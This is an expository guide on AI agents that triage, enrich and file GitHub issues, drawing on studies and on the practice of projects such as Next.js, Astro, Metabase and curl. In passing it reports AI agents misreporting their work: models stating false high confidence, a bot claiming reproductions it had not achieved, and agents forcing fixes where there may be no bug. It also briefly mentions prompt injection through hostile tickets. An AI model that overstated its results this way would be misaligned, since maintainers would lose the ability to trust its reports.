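Some duplicates never need to reach the agent. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a preview feature that shows people up to three possible matches while they write a ticket. The reporter knows the bug best, and if she ignores a bad suggestion, nobody has to undo anything.

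### Invalid reports

A report is invalid if the problem it describes isn't a fault in the project, for instance because the software is working as designed. *TianoForge* worked mainly from the text of the reports and caught only one of the four invalid ones in its sample.

Running the code makes a large difference. In *ISSUELIGHTER*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a container with the project's source code and let it run commands before deciding. They hand-checked 520 reports from three Python projects (pandas, scikit-learn and mypy) and tested the agent on 442 of them.

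| Method, using GPT-5 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs code | 96.2% | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Prompt that reads the text only | 78.5% | 89.7% | 63.8% |

The agent spent about two minutes and 4.5 cents on each report. It worked from a list of 13 reasons a report might be invalid. The most common was that the user had misunderstood how the software should behave. Without the list and the checking steps built on it, recall dropped to 55%, even though the agent could still run code. A project should therefore write down what it counts as invalid. Ran and colleagues drew up their list from reports that overlapped with those in the test, so it may fit another project less well.

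Four of the agent's 17 errors turned out to be right. In each, the agent had judged a report valid that maintainers had closed as invalid. Ran and colleagues sent the maintainers the agent's evidence in new tickets, and in all four cases the maintainers accepted it and merged a fix.

The precision would be lower on most trackers, because half the reports in the study were invalid. The agent wrongly rejected only three of 224 valid reports, or 1.3%. If 100 of a project's next 1,000 reports were invalid, then at the same rates the agent would catch 94 of them and wrongly reject 12 of the 900 valid ones. About one rejection in nine would be a mistake, so rejections should go on the morning list with the evidence attached.

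### Setting a confidence threshold

A team can let an agent act on the tickets it is sure about and send the others to a person. Let *t* be the cost of a person's check, *w* the cost of a wrong decision and *p* the probability that the agent is right. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, which is less than *t* when

*p* > 1 − *r*/*C*

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) uses an illustrative cost of 1 for having a person triage a support ticket and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. With those costs, the agent should act alone only when its probability of being right is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If a person takes half a minute to approve an action, as assumed earlier, the threshold is 0.75 when a wrong label takes two minutes to fix and 0.996 when a wrong closure wastes two hours.

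The formula requires the true probability, and a model's stated confidence may be far from it. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of 1.000 to all 1,000 of Gupta's test tickets and was right on 45.9%. A threshold of 0.80 would have let them all through, at an average cost of 0.541 × 5 ≈ 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 if a person had sorted every ticket.

The usual remedy is to run the model on tickets with known answers and replace its stated confidence with how often it was right. Gupta did this with 500 tickets, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence from 1.000 to 0.480. The new number is more accurate but doesn't help in choosing tickets, because every ticket still has the same score. Of eight combinations of model and prompt, seven had no tickets above 0.80 after the correction. The other, using Claude Haiku 4.5, had 19, and the model was right on all of them.

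These were small or older models, and their prompts named the categories without defining them, so a current model with good definitions should do better. A team still has to check, because a model can state high confidence whether or not it is accurate.

Gupta got more useful scores from a simple statistical classifier trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The costs below use the same scale, in which triage by a person costs 1.

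| Act alone at or above | Share of tickets handled | Share of those right | Average cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The lowest-cost threshold was 0.60, although the formula gives 0.80, because the classifier's scores understated its accuracy. In the table, it was right on about 85% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70 and about 73% of those it scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so its accuracy reached 80% near a score of 0.60. Gupta chose the threshold on one set of tickets and measured the costs on another, and a team should do the same.

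To check the 2 a.m. agent, a maintainer might label 200 tickets and compare the results with the agent's. Suppose the agent states a confidence of at least 0.9 on 120 of them and gets 102 right, or 85%. That is accurate enough for labels, which need 75%, but far short of the 99.6% needed for closures. A sample of 120 is also too small to establish 99.6% accuracy.

### Closing tickets

FixClaw used to close duplicates automatically if its confidence was above 0.95 and it had verified the link to the original. About once a quarter it closed a ticket that wasn't a duplicate, and each time this started an argument in a public thread. FixClaw's author switched the feature off, and now only people close tickets. At 60 tickets a month, one wrong closure a quarter is about one per 180 incoming tickets. The author still thought that was too many, which fits the calculation above, where 0.95 falls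 well short of 0.996.

Older bots close tickets or pull requests after a period of inactivity. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (2023) examined 20 large open-source projects that used one on pull requests. The bot helped clear the backlog, but the number of active contributors fell considerably after projects adopted it. Other factors may have contributed to the fall. According to the study, automatic closing draws the most negative reactions, especially when people think a closure was a mistake.

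In January 2025, Next.js, a web framework, began using a workflow to close tickets with no activity for two years, a threshold it later shortened to 18 months. Hernanz (2026) admits in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that this closed some reports the project should have kept, because an inactive ticket may describe a real bug that nobody has revisited.

Giving reporters a chance to object doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026), an analysis that Claude researched and wrote, describes the public tracker of Anthropic's coding agent as of March 2026. A bot posted possible duplicates on a new ticket, and another closed the ticket three days later unless its author objected with a thumbs-down. A third bot locked it against further comments seven days after that. If the bug was still there, the user had to file it again, and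 the first bot could match the new report to the locked one.

Bots had closed many of the 10,069 tickets labeled "duplicate", but azkore doesn't establish how many closures were wrong. In one group of 12 reports about saved sessions that vanished or wouldn't reopen, four were closed as duplicates while users were still reporting the fault. Treating three days of silence as consent is a slower version of the countdown that Apache Magpie rejects. Before proposing to close a duplicate, an agent should at least check that the original is still open or that its fix has shipped.

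Next.js replaced guesses based on a ticket's age with research by a new agent. The agent reads the ticket, looks for related fixes and, when needed, tries to reproduce the bug on current versions. It then looks for evidence against its own conclusion. A failed reproduction isn't enough by itself to recommend closing. The agent could not close tickets, so maintainers read its evidence and decided what to close. Between August 10 and September 4, 2026, the project closed 1,462 tickets, including some outside this review. The most common reason, at 37%, was that somebody had already fixed the bug.

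Next.js also lets anyone who opened or commented on a ticket appeal within 14 days of a maintainer closing it. They reply with a reason, and an automation reopens the ticket, since GitHub doesn't let ordinary reporters reopen a ticket someone else closed. By September 4, people had reopened only three of the 1,462 tickets.

Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right, and it probably is. But three is roughly the minimum number of mistakes, because many of the closures were less than 14 days old and people who reported a bug years ago may no longer read their notifications. People had also reviewed these closures first.

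The project has since let agents close the clearest cases alone, up to 25 a week. If the research agent gives a ticket a score of 80 or more, a second agent looks for reasons to keep it open, and both must agree. The score isn't a measured probability, so a team copying this design would have to check how often closing tickets with a score of 80 or more is correct on its own tracker. It would also need the appeal process in place before the first automatic closure.

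### A setting for each decision

| Decision | Starting setting | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Type or topic label | Act and report | A fixed list of labels that start no other software |
| "Possible duplicate" label | Act and report | The agent links the suspected original and leaves the ticket open |
| Priority, up or down | Propose | The agent gives its reason and similar recent tickets |
| Owner | Act and report | A list of current team members; no assignment when unsure |
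| Invalid report | Propose | The agent shows what it ran or which documentation it relied on |
| Close as a duplicate | Propose | The original is open, or its fix has shipped |
| Close as fixed or obsolete | Propose | Evidence from a current version, and a way for the reporter to appeal |
| Close for inactivity alone | Withhold the permission | The agent may research the ticket and propose another reason |

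## Adding information to existing tickets

In one of the 40 new tickets, the reporter says only that the app crashes when they open a project. The agent could improve this ticket by tidying the wording, asking for the missing details, reproducing the crash, diagnosing the cause, or suggesting a fix.

A comment the agent posts overnight becomes part of the instructions for whichever coding agent gets the ticket later. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) explains that when someone assigns a ticket to Copilot, it receives the title, the description and every earlier comment.

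### What helps a coding agent fix a bug

Developers tend to rank reproduction steps among the most useful parts of a bug report. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same information helps coding agents. The researchers took 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub tickets with the developers' own fixes and tests, and marked what each report contained. A simple coding agent then tried to fix every bug three times with each of three models (GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash).

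The table gives their results as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 3 raises a 50% chance of success to 75%. The figures adjust for the model, the difficulty of the bug, and the lengths of the report and the fix.

| Information in the report | Share of reports with it | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix, as code | 9% | 3.97 | 1.21 to 13.01 |
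| Suggested fix, in words | 19% | 3.16 | 1.41 to 7.07 |
| Name of the affected function | 18% | 2.07 | 0.95 to 4.54 |
| Reproduction steps | 85% | 1.89 | 0.70 to 5.12 |
| Expected behaviour | 66% | 1.18 | 0.60 to 2.30 |
| Links to other material | 46% | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.89 |

Only suggested fixes had a clear positive association with success. The interval for reproduction steps is wide enough to include a large benefit, so this table alone doesn't show that they are useless to agents.

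The removal tests are more informative. Bruno and colleagues took 65 reports that contained every main kind of information and deleted one kind at a time. Deleting the suggested fix multiplied the odds of success by 0.65, which would turn a 50% chance into 39%. Deleting the bug's location as well lowered the multiplier to 0.42, which would turn the same 50% into 30%. Deleting the reproduction steps and expected behaviour had no clear effect (a multiplier of 0.82). In reports already missing the location and suggested fix, deleting the steps and expected behaviour only lowered the multiplier from 0.42 to 0.38. The agents could probably work out how to trigger the bug from the description of what went wrong.

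People wrote the suggested fixes in this study, and most were right, so we can't conclude that an overnight agent should write one on every ticket. Of the 114 suggestions, 68 described the complete solution, 29 described part of it, 13 described a workable alternative, and four were misleading. Removing a complete suggestion lowered success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference. The benefit came mainly from tickets that already contained the answer, so an agent would have to find the answer first to provide the same benefit.

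Sayagh studied 3,180 of Copilot's pull requests and had a model score the ticket behind each one on 32 criteria. The merge rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for pull requests from self-contained tickets, 16.4 points higher for those from tickets with a small enough scope, and 6.1 points higher for those from tickets that suggested an approach. Maintainers merged 77% of the pull requests from tickets that scored well on all the helpful criteria, compared with 46% of those from tickets that scored badly on all of them.

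Tickets with good reproduction steps had a merge rate 11.5 points lower. This probably doesn't mean the steps do harm. Reproduction steps mostly appear in bug reports, and a bug is often harder than a routine chore such as configuring automatic updates. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty. The favourable results have the same problem, since an easy task is also easier to describe in a self-contained way.

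### Rewriting a ticket

*REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more thorough form of tidying. Its agent explored the code and rewrote each ticket under nine headings, including steps to reproduce, root cause and solution. It then wrote a fix from the new description and ran it against ten test scripts it had also written. If the fix failed any of them, the agent looked for contradictions, gaps and ambiguities in its description and tried again, for up to four rounds.

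Using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent resolved an average of 34.7% of the bugs and feature requests in samples from three benchmarks, compared with 24.7% for the best existing agent in the comparison. With only one round, REAgent averaged 25.7%, so almost all of its advantage came from testing the description and revising it.

Kuang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. Dropping the nine headings lowered the score by 3.3 percentage points on average. Replacing the test runs with another model's opinion of the description lowered it by 7.7 points, even though many of the tests were wrong. After four rounds, 31% to 56% of the tests were correct, depending on the model and benchmark.

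This is a weak case for letting an agent tidy tickets overnight. Neater structure helps a little, but editing the reporter's description can destroy evidence, such as the version number in the earlier example. If maintainers want a cleaner version, the agent can put a two-line summary on their morning list.

### Reproducing the bug

Reproducing a bug overnight is worthwhile even if coding agents can manage without reproduction steps, since a test that fails because of the bug can show whether a diagnosis is right and whether a later fix works. *ReProAgent* (2026) notes that reporters rarely supply such a test.

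A failing test also allows a better diagnosis. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) describes FORECAST, a tool that runs failing and passing tests and records where they diverge. Suppose a function should return the middle of three numbers. A passing test and a failing test may run the same line, but only the failing one reaches it with *y* smaller than *x*. FORECAST lists such differences in the order they occur and appends the list to the ticket.

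Smytzek and colleagues tried this with five coding agents on 300 tickets. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 70.9% of the bugs with the list and 48.5% without it. For the open model Qwen3.5, the figures were 56.1% and 31.2%. In a follow-up with one of the agents, providing the failing tests and their output produced 40% of the gain, while listing only the suspicious locations produced 9%.

FORECAST needs a failing test to start from, and the experiment used tests written by the developers. An overnight agent would have to write its own, and some of them would be wrong. The diagnosis also took a median of 40 minutes of computing per ticket. At that rate, 40 tickets would take about 27 hours one after another, so a team would have to choose which tickets to diagnose.

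An agent often fails to reproduce a bug if it can't interact with the running software. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), scripts that a model wrote in one go reproduced fewer than 5% of bugs in web interfaces. They often failed because they missed some setup or couldn't handle a page that changed. The agent needs a test environment where it can see what happened and adjust. That environment should contain no credentials, for the reasons given in the section on hostile tickets.

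An agent that only reads the code can easily declare a bug fixed when it isn't. In *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts*, Streed, who maintains the workflow tool Prefect, describes a report that a worker process crashed when a container had finished and already been removed. The code seemed to handle this case because it caught the "not found" error that Docker returns. But the reporter was using Podman, a Docker substitute that returns a general server error instead.

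### When the diagnosis is wrong

The most direct evidence on bad suggestions comes from *XYEval*, a Google DeepMind paper. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct fix for each ticket and had it write a plausible but wrong suggestion starting with "I think". They put this in the ticket in place of any suggestion from the reporter, then measured how many tickets coding agents could still resolve.

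| Model | Resolved, original ticket | Resolved, misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% |

These results are for SWE-bench Verified. On a harder benchmark, four of the five models also did worse, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better. Agents that failed had usually accepted the suggestion early in the run, most often without questioning it. A general warning about misleading suggestions barely helped on SWE-bench Verified. With the warning, Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 72.8% instead of 70.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better.

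Smytzek and colleagues found no such harm when they gave agents the diagnosis of a different bug from the same project. The agents resolved about as many tickets as they did with no diagnosis, probably because the diagnosis obviously didn't fit the ticket and they ignored it. A wrong diagnosis from a triage agent would be more like the ones in *XYEval*, because the agent would have written it after reading the ticket and the relevant code.

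A rough calculation shows how often a suggested fix has to be right to do more good than harm. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are right, *b* the gain from a right one and *h* the loss from a wrong one. On average, suggestions help when

*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If the 11% from Bruno and colleagues means that a correct suggestion gains 11 percentage points, and a wrong one loses 7.2 to 16.5 points, as in the table above, the agent has to be right about 40% to 60% of the time to break even. The two studies used different models, and the *XYEval* suggestions were deliberately wrong, so the true threshold could be some way outside this range. The estimate also leaves out the time people lose to a wrong suggestion.

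An agent could plausibly fall on either side of that threshold. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents had to find bugs in interactive software, 43.8% of runs identified the root cause. An agent working from a ticket would have a head start, because someone has already reported the bug. But *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests diagnosis in distributed systems, found that agents often reached the relevant code but misidentified the cause, so naming the right file is little evidence that an agent's explanation is correct.

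In *SWEeper-Bench*, about 94% of the runs that found the cause went on to fix the bug. An overnight agent can therefore check its diagnosis by trying a fix based on it in the test environment, and drop the diagnosis if the failing test still fails. This check removes many wrong diagnoses, though a passing test doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

Streed argues against cautious wording. He says a confident wrong verdict gets corrected quickly because someone pushes back, whereas "this may have been addressed" leaves the ticket as unclear as before. That is a good argument when a person reads the comment first, and Streed reviews every public comment before it goes out. But in an unattended run, the next reader may be a coding agent that accepts the verdict and starts work. His other rule, that the agent should either show the evidence for its claim or say that it can't confirm it, works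 better there.

### Astro's pipeline

Astro's maintainers go furthest in adding information to tickets, with a pipeline that goes from a new bug report to a fix the reporter can install. Phillips says they first ran the agent on their own machines and moved it into GitHub Actions once it worked. Each report now passes through four separate subagents.

1. The first tries to reproduce the bug.
2. The second adds logging to the code and looks for the cause.
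3. The third reads the tests, comments and documentation to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or intentional.
4. The fourth turns the reproduction into failing tests and tries to write a fix.

Each subagent passes its findings to the next in `report.md`. The maintainers split the work among subagents because a single agent tends to force a fix even when there may be no bug. A copy of the instructions in skills.sh's *triage* also tells the agent to give up after two attempts if a server won't start or a tool is missing, and to report what it has.

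The ticket's labels record its progress, starting with "triage needed" when it is new. If the agents find a fix, the pipeline builds a preview release and posts a summary, the full logs and installation instructions on the ticket. The reporter installs the preview in her own project, and if she confirms that it works, the ticket moves to "fix verified" and the pipeline opens a pull request. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Cuts Astro Github Issues by 85% with AI Agents* mentions a ticket from July 2026 that went through these steps.

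Astro's open tickets fell from over 200 to about 30, and Phillips says the team didn't close old tickets automatically. This is the team's own account, and the article also promotes the agent framework that grew out of the pipeline. There was no comparison group, so some of the drop may have come from maintainers paying more attention to the backlog. Phillips also doesn't say how many diagnoses were wrong or how many reporters never tried their preview.

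The reporter's test is a good check because she has the environment where the bug occurs. In Prefect's case, a reporter running Podman would have noticed at once that nothing had changed. But she can only confirm that her own problem is gone. Astro's agent repeatedly changed one condition in the code that reloads modules during development, and each time it fixed the reported bug but broke something else. A reporter could have approved any of those fixes. The agent stopped changing the condition after the maintainers added a code comment explaining its purpose.

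A reporter who tries the preview also runs code that an agent wrote and that, as far as Phillips describes, no maintainer has read. A hostile ticket could influence that code, so a more cautious team would have a maintainer read the change before the pipeline posts the link.

### Metabase's Repro-Bot

Metabase, which makes open-source data analysis software, chose a narrower design. In *Meet Repro-Bot, our GitHub issue triage agent*, Voxland (2026) explains that a person reads the ticket for signs of prompt injection, then starts the bot by adding a label. The bot works out which version and database the reporter used, sets up a matching environment and follows the reported steps. If the result is unclear, it tries again, making at most three attempts in total. When it reproduces the bug, it writes a failing test.

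Metabase's bot posts its report, including the bug's likely location, in the company's Linear tracker. Metabase prevents the report from syncing back to the public ticket. The team had also wanted the bot to fix bugs but dropped the idea because the wider task gave it more ways to fail.

Voxland admits that the bot sometimes reports reproducing a bug when it hasn't. In Metabase's design, a developer learns of the mistake from an internal report, while in Astro's, the person who filed the ticket may discover it by installing a preview that doesn't help. Neither team has published an error rate, so Metabase's design is the safer one to copy first. A team that wants the bot to run overnight can have a maintainer approve a batch of tickets in the afternoon.

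### What to post, and how

The agent can do most of this work unattended, because reproducing a bug in a sealed test environment changes nothing on the tracker. The settings below cover what it may then post on a public ticket.

| Kind of enrichment | Starting setting | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the description | Withhold the permission | The agent may summarise the ticket on the morning list |
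| Asking for missing details | Act and report | Fixed wording from a bot account, and only for details the agent can't find itself |
| Reproduction result | Propose | The log and any failing test come with it |
| Diagnosis | Propose | A change based on it made the failing test pass |
| Suggested fix | Propose | As for a diagnosis, and the project's other tests still pass |

For the crash ticket, the agent might draft this comment:

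> This automated check by triage-bot reproduced the bug on version 3.2 on Linux. The app exits with "index out of range" when the project folder is empty. The log and a failing test are attached. The check was not run on Windows or macOS. A possible cause, which a maintainer has not yet reviewed, is that the file list has no check for zero entries.

A few rules keep such comments useful:

- The agent adds a comment, marked as automated, and leaves the reporter's words alone. If the agent misunderstood the report, the original is still there to compare.
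- It attaches the commands it ran, the versions it used and the output, and keeps what it observed apart from what it inferred.
- When it fails to reproduce a bug, it says so and names the environment. "Not reproduced on version 3.2 with Docker" would have left room for the Podman bug, while "cannot reproduce" sounds like a verdict on the reporter.
- If it refers to another ticket, it summarises the relevant part. Bruno and colleagues suggest this because agents did worse on reports with links, perhaps because the details they needed were elsewhere.
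- On later runs it edits its existing comment, because every new one notifies all the subscribers. The exception is when its conclusion changes. Someone who read the old version may never look at it again, so a reversal needs a new comment.

A maintainer who rejects a diagnosis should delete it before assigning the ticket to a coding agent. Replying "this is wrong" may be enough for a person, but the agent would still receive the wrong diagnosis along with the correction.

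## Creating new tickets

So far, the agent in the 2 a.m. run has worked only on tickets that somebody else opened. It could also open its own, for instance when it reads the code to diagnose a crash and notices another bug that no user has reported.

Unlike triage, creating a ticket adds to a team's queue. Someone has to read the ticket, decide whether the problem is real, and then fix it or explain why not. False reports may take nearly as much work as real ones. Ran and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning compilers in which 41.7% of reports were false alarms and took about as long to handle. The effort of writing limits how many tickets people file, but an agent can produce them faster than anyone can read them.

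### How reliable AI-involved reports are

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit*, examined 120,918 bug reports that people and agents filed for 100 popular GitHub projects and the Linux kernel between January 2024 and September 2026. One language model classified every report and its discussion, a second model repeated the work, and three reviewers settled the disagreements.

The researchers counted a report as AI-involved if AI found the bug, AI helped a person who ran into it, or a maintainer suspected that AI wrote the report. The share of such reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Reports of bugs found by AI rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers usually classified reports with undisclosed AI use as "other".

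The total number of reports stayed fairly level, so most of these projects weren't flooded. But the study left out projects with more than 4,000 tickets over the period, and those may be the most likely to be flooded.

| Kind of report | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid, among those with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the bug | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| A person found it and AI helped | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
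| A maintainer suspected AI | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| All AI-involved reports | 31.2% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| Other reports | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

AI's apparent advantage in the last column, 61% to 51%, disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and the same quarter. AI-involved reports are mostly recent, and nearly half come from Python projects, so the overall percentages are not a like-for-like comparison.

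The reports in the first row are the closest to what an unattended agent would file. Maintainers never reached a clear verdict on 62% of them, and replied to fewer than one in five within 30 days. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 71 closed with no verdict and no comments. An agent can therefore file an accurate ticket that achieves nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a bug no user has encountered, especially when nobody is there to answer questions about it.

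Accuracy is improving quickly. Among AI-involved reports that got a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points per quarter, which would take it from 50% to about 70% in a year. But the share of reports without a verdict also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, so the valid share is measured on a shrinking proportion of reports.

### Which kinds of AI help go with valid reports

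Liu and colleagues also looked at what people had used AI for. The table gives odds ratios again, this time for a report being valid. The last column shows what each ratio would do to a report that otherwise had a 50% chance of being valid.

| What AI did | Odds ratio | 95% interval | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced or tested the bug | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 69% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 59% |
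| Suggested a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 58% |
| Wrote the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 51% |
| Searched for related information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 48% |
| Helped with debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 40% |

Only the first two results remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors. They don't prove that using AI to reproduce bugs makes reports better, because careful reporters may be more likely to ask for it. But it could help, because a reporter who tries to reproduce a false bug will often fail and never file it. Having AI write the report doesn't filter out false bugs in this way, since a model can describe them as neatly as real ones.

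A bug report can include an unreliable reproducer (a script or set of steps meant to trigger the bug). Maintainers rejected 23.53% of openly AI-written reproducers, compared with 5.14% of the others. The AI rate is uncertain because it is based on only 34 reproducers, eight of which maintainers rejected, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

Two of the study's examples show the difference between guessing at a bug and finding one. In January 2026, an automated security tool reported ten suspected security problems to Browser-use, a project for controlling web browsers with AI. One report described an attack that would work "if" an outsider could control a certain web address, but that address was fixed in the code. In March, someone told OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that one function's check for missing keys was reversed. The report explained in a few sentences what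 the code was meant to do and what it did, and said that Claude had found the problem. A maintainer confirmed the bug and promised a fix with new tests.

Liu and colleagues then filed 53 reports of their own, for bugs their AI tools had found by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail). Each report gave the version, the affected component, the smallest input that triggered the failure, the commands to run and the resulting error trace. Before filing each report, the submitter reran the reproducer on the latest version, and colleagues checked that the test wasn't misusing the software. The reports disclosed the use of AI, and the submitter stayed available for questions.

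Maintainers confirmed 37 of the 53 reports (69.81%) and rejected two. The researchers compare this with 25.51% for AI-found bugs in their dataset, but fuzzing produces visible failures, so its reports are often valid anyway. Among reports with a verdict, 95% of theirs were valid, against 73% of all fuzzing reports in the dataset. This comparison is fairer and still suggests the checks helped. The other 14 reports had no verdict when the paper came out, so even careful reports can be left waiting for one.

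### curl in 2026

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and a small team maintains it. At the start of 2026 it was the best-known example of AI-written reports doing harm. daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, a post by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, explains why the project would stop paying for security reports on January 31. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. In July 2025, Stenberg had estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, so one false report could cost anywhere from 1.5 to 12 hours of work.

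By April the confirmed share was back at around 16%, according to Liu and colleagues. Reports were also arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to lists.haxx.se's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* (2026), one of Stenberg's weekly emails. More than 20 other open-source projects told him, in what he called a totally unscientific poll, that they saw the same trend. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compares to two months' worth two years earlier. Even at the lowest estimate of 1.5 hours per report, that day's reports added 27 hours of work.

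The curl maintainers have tried several ways to cope, including refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the team could rest and work on other code again. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it. He wrote that the October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities.

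Since October 26, reporters have had to file less serious vulnerabilities as ordinary public tickets, so that outsiders can help. *Scrutinize our assessments* (daniel.haxx.se) describes how a maintainer first labels each ticket "assess", then replaces that label with a severity level or one marking the ticket as just a bug.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers had asked for the scan. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, since its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, though most of them exaggerated how serious it was. About two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

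Stenberg wrote in October that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the challenge was now "high volume, high quality". By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the 87 its bounty programme had produced in nearly seven years.

Ending the payments may have put off careless reporters, and daniel.haxx.se records a quiet spell just afterwards, but that can't explain why accurate reports then multiplied. Better models and tools are a more likely reason, since all of the hundreds of reports in the months before October involved AI. A team that looked at curl in January and decided that AI couldn't find real bugs has reason to look again. Teams may still be right that they don't have time for the reports, because they have to fix the bugs in accurate ones as well as read them.

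### A queue that grows while the tickets get better

In a made-up example, an agent opens 15 tickets every weeknight and the team settles 10 each workday, by fixing the bug, rejecting the ticket or deciding to live with the problem. The queue grows by five tickets each workday. After four weeks, 100 tickets are waiting, and if the team takes them in order, a new one waits ten workdays. After 12 weeks, 300 are waiting and a new one waits six weeks.

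If a user reports lost data on that last day, her ticket goes into the same queue. The team can move it forward only if somebody reads the new tickets and finds it, which takes time away from settling tickets.

Better tickets don't solve this. If 40% of the agent's 15 nightly tickets are real, a perfect filter that took none of the team's time would leave six, and the team could easily keep up. If 80% are real, the same filter would leave 12, and the queue would grow by two a day. Something similar happened to curl between January and October.

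The team may also slow down. A poor ticket often takes only a few minutes to dismiss, according to daniel.haxx.se, while a real bug needs a fix, a test and a review. Agents could write the fixes, but people would then have to review them.

### Checks before filing

An agent should therefore write its findings as private drafts, which nobody has to read, and discard most of them before showing any to a person.

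The agent first searches for duplicates, as it does during triage, but here it must include closed tickets. Otherwise, an agent with no memory of earlier nights may file the same odd behaviour every night, even after a maintainer has explained that it is intentional. The agent must also search its own earlier drafts. If a draft matches an open ticket, any new evidence can go on the morning list as a proposed comment. Suppose the search removes five drafts.

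The ten remaining drafts each need a reproduction. Maintainers rejected nearly a quarter of AI-written reproducers, so the agent's claim that one works isn't enough. An ordinary script should run each reproduction on the latest version of the code, in a fresh environment with no credentials, and drop the draft if the failure doesn't appear. Documentation mistakes have nothing to run, so the agent can instead quote the wrong sentence beside the code that contradicts it. Suppose five of the ten drafts pass these checks.

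A working reproducer shows what the software does but not that it's wrong. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers spent hours on them and accepted one. Stenberg explains on daniel.haxx.se that three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Each draft should cite the documented behaviour that the software violates. It should also describe a realistic way for a user to encounter the problem, because Stenberg complains of reports that depend on combinations of options nobody would use. If the agent can't supply both, it should drop the draft. The report to Browser-use would have failed this check, since no outsider could set the address.

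### A cap tied to review capacity

Suppose four drafts remain after these checks. The agent may file only as many as the team has time to handle after dealing with everyone else's tickets. If users file seven tickets a day and the team can settle ten, there seems to be room for three more.

Three is too many, because tickets don't arrive evenly and some take much longer than others. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times are both random, the average time from filing to settlement is

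1 / (*s* − *a*) days

where *s* is the number of tickets the team can settle in a day and *a* is the number that arrive.

| Agent's tickets per day | All tickets per day | Average time to settle one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | A third of a day |
| 1 | 8 | Half a day |
| 2 | 9 | 1 day |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 2 days |
| 3 | 10 | Grows without limit |

A real team won't match these figures, partly because the agent's tickets all arrive at once. But delays in any queue rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity, so a cap of two tickets a night is safer here. GitHub's workflows default to an even lower cap of one new ticket per run.

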